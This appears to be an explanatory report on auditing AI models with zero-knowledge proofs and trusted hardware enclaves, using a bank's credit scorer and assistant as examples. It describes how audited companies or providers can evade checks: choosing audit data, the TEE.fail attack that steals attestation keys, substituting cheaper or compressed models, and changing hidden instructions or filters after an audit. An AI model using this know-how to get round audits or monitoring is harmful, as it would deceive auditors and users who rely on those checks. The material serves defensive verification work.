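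In experiments with this type of attack, one model was over 99% accurate in the audit and less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. Another showed almost no difference between men and women in the audit and almost the largest possible difference afterwards. The cryptography worked correctly each time, since the committed model did give the proved answers. A proof of correct training would not have helped, because the company cheated in its choice of data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data also tended to miss the attack.

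The researchers examined nine earlier proof schemes and found that three were vulnerable to such attacks. Three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used public data, which is common. For example, the survey *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes a system for proving that a committed model reaches a minimum accuracy on public datasets, which any company can study before committing to a model.

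When the auditor draws the test cases after the commitment, ordinary statistics apply again. Let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate, and suppose the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ. A model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ then passes a test of *n* random cases with a probability of at most:

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is less than 0.07%. If the acceptable rate is 5%, the auditor passes any model with a measured rate of up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin requires 40,000 cases.

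The auditor also needs new cases for every audit, because the bank has seen the old ones. These are hard to get in time if the bank retrains its scorer every three months, since it can take years to learn which borrowers repay. A check of approval rates is easier to repeat because it does not need repayment data.

Having the bank commit to a model before it sees the test data offers no protection if the auditor secretly gives it the data early. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers companies that cheat with an auditor's help. Its system collects reports from several auditors over many rounds, so honest auditors can compare each new report with earlier ones. Using a public source of random numbers to choose the test cases after the bank commits could also help.

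Some claims depend on training data, which the company chooses. For instance, a company can prove that it used a training method designed to limit the influence of any one person's record, but Luck and colleagues point out that it can defeat the limit by including many copies of the same record. They suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave open how to do this efficiently and securely.

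### A credit scorer with proofs

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, first published in October 2025, applies zero-knowledge proofs to a credit scorer much like the bank's. A financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model, without revealing the model. Each proof covers one score and shows that the committed model produces it from an approved input. To prove a difference in approval rates, the institution would need a proof for every test application, or a further proof of the calculation that combines them.

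Before the audit, a software architect and a machine-learning engineer write a specification that gives the audit's purpose, the model and lifecycle stage to be examined, the proof system, and the reasons for accepting that system's weaknesses. The audit's configuration files come from this document, so it serves as a small system model. A central program then runs the audit in four steps (setup, key exchange, proof and verification) and, before each one, checks that the necessary files exist. Separate adapters connect this program to the proof software, so the institution can change proof systems without rewriting the rest.

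The commitment covers the weights, the program that runs them and any tables the program uses. Changing any of these invalidates earlier proofs. Another commitment fixes the list of approved inputs, so the institution cannot substitute an easier applicant.

The proposed proof software, ezkl, relies on public parameters that many people generate together, which are safe if at least one participant was honest. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break this kind of proof. The researchers accept that risk because they expect an audit proof to matter for only five to ten years. Other proof systems are believed to resist quantum computers, but their proofs are larger and slower to check.

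The researchers measured the time for a single prediction on a desktop computer:

| Model | Proof software | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple income model, 110 parameters | ezkl | 0.61 s | 0.16 s | 33.2 KB |
| The same income model | snarkjs | 0.41 s | 0.33 s | 20.7 KB |
| Small neural network for credit, 7,800 parameters | ezkl | 0.74 s | 0.15 s | 20.8 KB |

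The credit network calculates a score in less than seven millionths of a second, and proving that score takes about 110,000 times as long. This is still practical for an occasional audit, since proofs for 10,000 applications would take about two hours to produce and about 25 minutes to check. For these small models, coordinating the software accounted for 29% to 38% of the total time.

The results for larger models are harder to interpret. The researchers tested five versions of an image-recognition network, with between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters, and each proof took about 7.8 seconds. They say the times match because ezkl rounds the size of every calculation up to the next power of two, which made all five the same size. But the largest version does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, and this rounding can hide only about a twofold difference. They also ran each version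 only once, so these times are a poor guide to how proving time grows with model size.

The software reports "compliant" when a proof passes. That word is too strong, because the proof shows only that the approved model produced the score. The researchers say the auditor must combine the proof with other evidence before issuing a certificate.

### Turning a neural network into whole numbers

These proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a very large prime, much as hours wrap around at twelve. They express a calculation as an *arithmetic circuit*, a sequence of additions and multiplications. A neural network uses fractions, so the software multiplies each one by a scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale factor of 4,096, a weight of 0.3724 becomes 1,525, which stands for about 0.3723.

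Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the factor twice, so the software has to divide the product by it. The circuit has no division, but the bank can supply the answer and prove that it is right. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use the following rule for *b*, the result of dividing *a* by *c* and rounding to the nearest whole number:

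2a + c = 2c × b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

To divide 18 by 5, the bank supplies b = 4 and r = 1, since 36 + 5 = 40 + 1. If it claimed that b = 3, it would need r = 11, but r must be below 10. For steps that additions and multiplications cannot easily express, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the bank proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

Rounding can change a model's answers. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded down instead of to the nearest number, the accuracy of three image-recognition models fell by about 10 to 11 percentage points. With their better method and a large scale factor, models trained in whole numbers came within 0.7 points of the accuracy of models trained the ordinary way. But increasing the scale factor from 4,096 to 32,768 for more precision also raised the time to prove one training step from 48 seconds to almost five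 and a half minutes.

The proved result therefore applies to the rounded model, not the original. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* gives a relative error of up to 0.1% for current software. On a score near the bank's cut-off of 620, that is about 0.6 points, enough to turn an approval into a refusal. If 60 of the 10,000 women in a test score that close to the cut-off, rounding could change the women's approval rate by up to 0.6 percentage points. A proved difference of 1.7 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates might then be 2.3 percentage points in the original model, which exceeds a limit of two.

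The bank can avoid this problem by using the rounded scorer for its customers as well. Otherwise, it could choose a larger scale factor or prove a separate limit on the rounding error.

### From small models to language models

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, has two parts. The company first proves that it trained the committed model on a committed dataset. It can then answer an auditor's questions about the data or the weights, with a proof for each answer. The researchers estimated what several audits would cost in rented computing:

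| Question | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Does a film recommender rank an item lower than it should? | $0.42 to estimate the rank within 5%, or $10.59 within 1% |
| Do 1,020 training images include a copyrighted picture? | $108 |
| How would the film recommender behave if it had been trained differently? | $8,456 |

The paper compares the $8,456 cost with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. But a financial audit covers a whole company and includes the accountants' work, while the $8,456 covers only the cost of computing an answer about one small model.

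South and colleagues found that proofs take much longer for more complex models. Proving one prediction took 2.9 seconds for a random forest, a type of model that a bank might well use. It took 46 minutes for a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, and making the proofs also required a 219-gigabyte file. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and their method needs a proof for each piece. Proving 10,000 pieces one after another would take about 322 days.

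Specialised methods soon made proofs possible for much larger models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 test cases would take one processor about 104 days, or 100 processors about a day. A large company could do that for an important claim, but not for every conversation with a customer.

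*zkLLMPoT* (2026) deals with claims about a language model's overall performance. The company publishes the model's architecture, the test texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. It then proves that the committed model earns that score on those texts, without revealing the weights or intermediate results. This is close to what an auditor needs, but the score can only measure how well the model predicts text. To prove that a chatbot rarely gives harmful advice, the company would also need a reliable way to score its replies. If another AI model did the scoring, the company would have to prove that model's computation too.

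### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof cannot show that the metric is the right one. The bank could prove equal approval rates even if the law required equal error rates. The metric could also be carelessly defined. The German credit records, for example, could pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on which outcome the program counted, and either result could have a valid proof.

A proof also cannot show that the test data are representative. If the bank removes inconvenient applications before the auditor draws a sample, even a random one will be misleading.

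Finally, the bank may not use the committed scorer for customers' decisions. South and colleagues suggest letting customers and auditors challenge individual decisions. The bank gives each decision immediately and must later prove, if challenged, that the committed scorer produced it. If the bank secretly used another scorer that changed 5% of decisions, an auditor who collected 100 random decisions from customers and demanded a proof of each would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. To cover every decision without a proof for each one, the auditor would need evidence from the computers that run the scorer, such as an attestation from protected hardware.

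## Running an audit inside protected hardware: Attestable Audits

If the bank ran its scorer in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, the processor could produce signed evidence of which program handled each application. This would take a small fraction of the computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires.

### Isolation, measurement and attestation

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the owner of a rented computer could cheat a customer. The owner could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

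The chip creates a temporary key whenever an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key never leaves the chip and disappears when the enclave stops, so the owner's administrators see only encrypted data.

To prevent the second, the machine measures its software. As each layer loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, the layer before it calculates the new layer's hash, or cryptographic fingerprint. The chip collects these hashes in a report and produces the attestation by signing the report with a private key, derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The customer also sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in the report so that the owner cannot reuse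 an old report.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, outsiders can build the program themselves and compare the hashes. Somebody also has to read the code, because the hashes would still match if the program copied every input to its owner, or if the operating system let an administrator log in and change the program after the attestation.

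Anyone who relies on an attestation therefore trusts the chip maker to keep its signing keys secret and to write sound firmware, which is closed-source and which outsiders cannot rebuild. They also trust the people who reviewed the rest of the software and whoever guards the server's building.

### Preparing, auditing and using the model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for an auditor and a company that do not trust each other. The company wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test secret so that the company cannot train its model on the questions. The protocol has three steps:

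1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the company sends it in encrypted form to another enclave, which compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits. This enclave publishes an attestation linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave creates an encryption key and attests to it. The company and the auditor each check the attestation, then use the key to send in the model and the test. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result, publishes an attestation in a public log and shuts down.
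3. **Use.** Another enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. It sends each user a signed statement that links their question and the reply to the model and its audit result.

An applicant who got bad advice from the bank's assistant could show a regulator the signed statement as evidence that the advice came from a model with a good audit result.

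The published pseudocode needs a correction before anyone builds the system. The audit attestation is supposed to link the model and the test to the result, but the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test, so someone could attach a different result.

The preparation step also lets a company serve the original model while relying on an audit of the compressed one. The attestation shows how the compressed model was made, but not that it behaves like the original.

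Schnabl and colleagues set six goals for the protocol:

| Goal | What it requires | How the protocol pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the weights and the model's code | Hashes of both |
| Audit verifiability | The result comes from an approved version of the test | Hashes of the test code and data |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test stay secret | Encryption keys that exist only inside the enclave |
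| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect and rebuild the audit environment | Published build instructions and a public log |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next | A fresh enclave with empty memory for each session |
| Output verifiability | Users can check that a reply came from the audited model | A signed statement with each reply |

"Attestable Audits" assumes two types of attacker. A network attacker can intercept, change or forge messages, although the protocol does not try to stop one who only blocks the service. A physical or privileged attacker controls the host machine and may copy its memory, return it to an earlier state, or infer secrets from indirect signals such as timing. The protocol relies on the enclave's isolation and encrypted memory to defend against this attacker. It does not prevent a user who asks enough well-chosen questions from possibly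 extracting information about the model from its replies.

### Speed, cost and compression

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, a service of the cloud company AWS, with four processor cores and no graphics processor. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news articles to summarise (XSum) and real user messages that may provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat). They repeated the tests without an enclave on three other set-ups:

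| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

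The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of processor cores without an enclave, but it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger rented machine. Running without a graphics processor added far more to the cost. Attestable Audits states that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but the prices it lists give a ratio of 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

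Small audits are still affordable. At these rates, writing 500 summaries of 38 tokens each, the median length, would cost about $1.10 and take just under three hours. Copying the model into the enclave added two minutes at most.

The effect of compression on the model is harder to determine. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model on the multiple-choice questions, but the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format. Counting only readable answers, the compressed model scored 57.4%. In a separate comparison on the same basis, the 4-bit version scored 56.2% and an 8-bit version scored 57.5%.

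The safety evidence is too limited to show a difference between the 4-bit model and the original. The 4-bit model gave 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 4%. To apply the result to the original model, an auditor would need a much larger test of both versions.

### Cost and trust compared with a proof

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the proof system zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. The enclave prototype, which runs a smaller model, would generate that many tokens in about 18 minutes.

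In return for this speed, users have to trust more people. Someone who steals a chip's signing key can sign a statement about an audit that never took place, whereas a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a key inside the company's own server.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. A forger who wanted to convince everyone would then have to break all of them. But this makes the weights and the test less safe, because a thief can read them by breaking any one enclave.

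### Protected graphics processors and the first pilots

Newer graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, can themselves run inside a protected environment. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 with and without protection. Protection reduced throughput by about 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once, so a busy commercial service would lose little speed.

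White-box audits have a higher overhead. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells protected computing, describes a demonstration by the organisation Pour Demain in which auditors could record and alter a model's internal activity without receiving its weights. This added 33–38% overhead.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first pilot with an AI company, a 2024 test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The test used no secret models or data. They ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five entries from a biology dataset.

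*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that Google announced in August 2026, in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute for AI evaluation, tested it on prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had kept in reserve and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

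The program that runs a commercial model is often secret too, so the auditor cannot read it to check that it doesn't copy the test. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company hide parts of the code if the enclave ensures that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. For Gemini, replacing all of Google's proprietary components with public ones would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted a program that it could not fully inspect.

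Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild identical copies of the operating system. The pilot is good evidence that an evaluator can keep a test from leaking into training data by accident, but weaker evidence that the setup would prevent deliberate deception, because the audited company controlled so much of the system meant to constrain it. The technical report, written largely by Google staff, contains no safety scores.

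Larger models will be harder to test because they need many processors working together. Trask and colleagues plan to test them next, but they consider legal agreements and code review bigger obstacles than computing costs.

Other organisations are building similar arrangements. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of developers and data owners. Anthropic has described a design for its own servers in which a "keyserver" controls which protected environments may decrypt data, and is exploring whether outside parties could run independent keyservers. Independent keyservers would matter to an auditor because a company that runs the only keyserver can decide alone which software to trust.

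### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). SC Media explains that the attack exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same place in memory always look the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore learn from repetitions in the encrypted data without first having the key.

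The researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations, even on fully updated machines. With a stolen key, they could run an AI program with no protection and still pass the check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors, which relies on the main processor's attestation. SecurityWeek reports that two other recent attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older type of memory.

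AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack worked but announces no fix, because AMD's protection was not designed to cover physical attacks. Intel did not plan a fix either, according to SC Media.

The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators. In an audit, though, the party most likely to cheat is the audited company, which may own the server. A $1,000 device costs little compared with the value of a favourable audit. The attack therefore undermines Schnabl and colleagues' claim that encrypted memory keeps out physical attackers, at least on the Intel and AMD systems, which they also intended their protocol for. TEE.fail did not target their AWS prototype, but Amazon both makes the protection used there and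 owns the building that houses the server.

An auditor can reduce the risk by using a data centre that the audited company does not control, and by recording where the server was and who could access it. Software flaws are easier to handle because the attestation identifies the software version, so users can reject versions with known weaknesses.

### Testing which model a provider serves

A user whose provider offers no attestation has to judge which model is running from its replies. Cai and colleagues found that simple tests of the replies fail. Asking a model its name is unreliable, because a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" can change the answer. Programs trained to distinguish a model's text from text by its compressed version were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

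The obvious alternative is to run a copy of the audited model, turn off all randomness and compare the two sets of replies word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions to several commercial services, and none of the replies exactly matched those from their own copy.

Some of the services may not have been cheating, because rounding can also change a model's output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the same processor may change the order depending on how many other users it is serving. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything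 after it may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times with randomness off and produced 80 different replies.

An auditor therefore has to tolerate some differences, and a provider can try to hide a cheaper model within that tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the tolerance by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Over 98% of tokens then match. When tokens differ, the auditor measures how much higher their own copy of the model scored its token than the provider's, and averages this difference over many tokens.

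*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the claimed model. For each reply, it calculates how surprising the words are to that copy:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is its surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the average surprise under the model's predictions at that point, and σ² is the variance. An honest provider's settings usually shift z for all replies together, so the method first adjusts for the shift. It then counts the replies whose z still exceeds 3 and compares that count with what the claimed model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

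These methods require the weights, so an outsider can't use them on a secret model. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, instead ask the provider to publish a commitment to its model and to each reply's intermediate results. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, then reveals their identity after receiving the reply and demands a proof of how far the calculation was from that of the committed model. The error rates differ widely:

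| Method | False alarms | Share of cheating detected |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Threshold set for 1% of honest batches | Compression to 4 bits: nearly all batches of 300 tokens |
| *API-TAIL* | At most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest services | Another model answers 10% of requests: 0–100% of audits with 200 requests, median 99% |
| Guo and colleagues | Estimated at under 0.001% of honest replies | Compression to 8 bits: 1.3–10.3% of replies; a smaller model: 42–99% of replies |

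A false-alarm rate of 6.9% is too high for automatic penalties. With independent monthly audits, the honest service with that rate would have about a 58% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year. The 26 services also exclude any that openly add their own instructions, use very strong compression or ignore the requested settings. *API-TAIL* was worst at detecting cheating when an older release of the same model, served by its developer, answered a quarter of the requests. It detected this in only 7% of audits.

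The method of Karvonen and colleagues can also miss small changes. When they allowed for different types of processor, it could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in one of their three models. One legitimate program for running that model differed from the others about as much as a mild form of compression did, so an auditor has to decide which differences to accept before setting the threshold.

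Guo and colleagues can work with a low detection rate per reply because they check many replies. If a provider cheats on a share α of requests and each check detects a false reply with probability d, the number of checks needed to keep the chance of escape down to η is:

N = ln η / ln(1 − α × d)

For α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests, the number rises to about 30,000. The calculation fails if the provider recognises the auditor's account and treats it better. Guo and colleagues' prototype produces its proofs in an Intel enclave of a type that TEE.fail broke, although they present their method as free of trusted hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove this dependence but require much more computation.

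### The same weights in a different system

Even if the weights match exactly, users may not get the system the auditor tested. Karvonen and colleagues describe a software fault at Anthropic that often prevented the model from choosing the most likely word and went unnoticed for weeks. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. They also report that when some companies served the open model Kimi K2, its tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version.

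At the bank, all of these changes would leave the hash of the assistant's weights the same:

| Change | Possible effect | What the attestation should also cover |
|---|---|---|
| New hidden instructions (system prompt) | The assistant encourages applicants to round up their income | The full text of the instructions |
| A weaker filter | It answers requests that it refused during the audit | The filter's version and settings |
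| A new tool | It can edit applications as well as read them | The list of tools and their permissions |
| New routing rules | A cheaper model answers at busy times | The model behind each reply |

The bank can put the instructions, the filter and the tool permissions inside the enclave's measured software, so that changing any of them changes the attestation. The auditor has to decide which changes require a new test. Adding permission to edit applications does, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions probably doesn't.

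A tool may also depend on something outside the enclave. If the assistant looks up the bank's lending rules in a database, an employee can edit the database and change the assistant's advice without changing the attestation. The bank would have to fix and record the version of the rules as well.

Routing most questions to another machine is harder to detect because the audited enclave can keep running with a valid attestation. The bank's app would have to check each reply for a valid signed statement and reject any reply without one.
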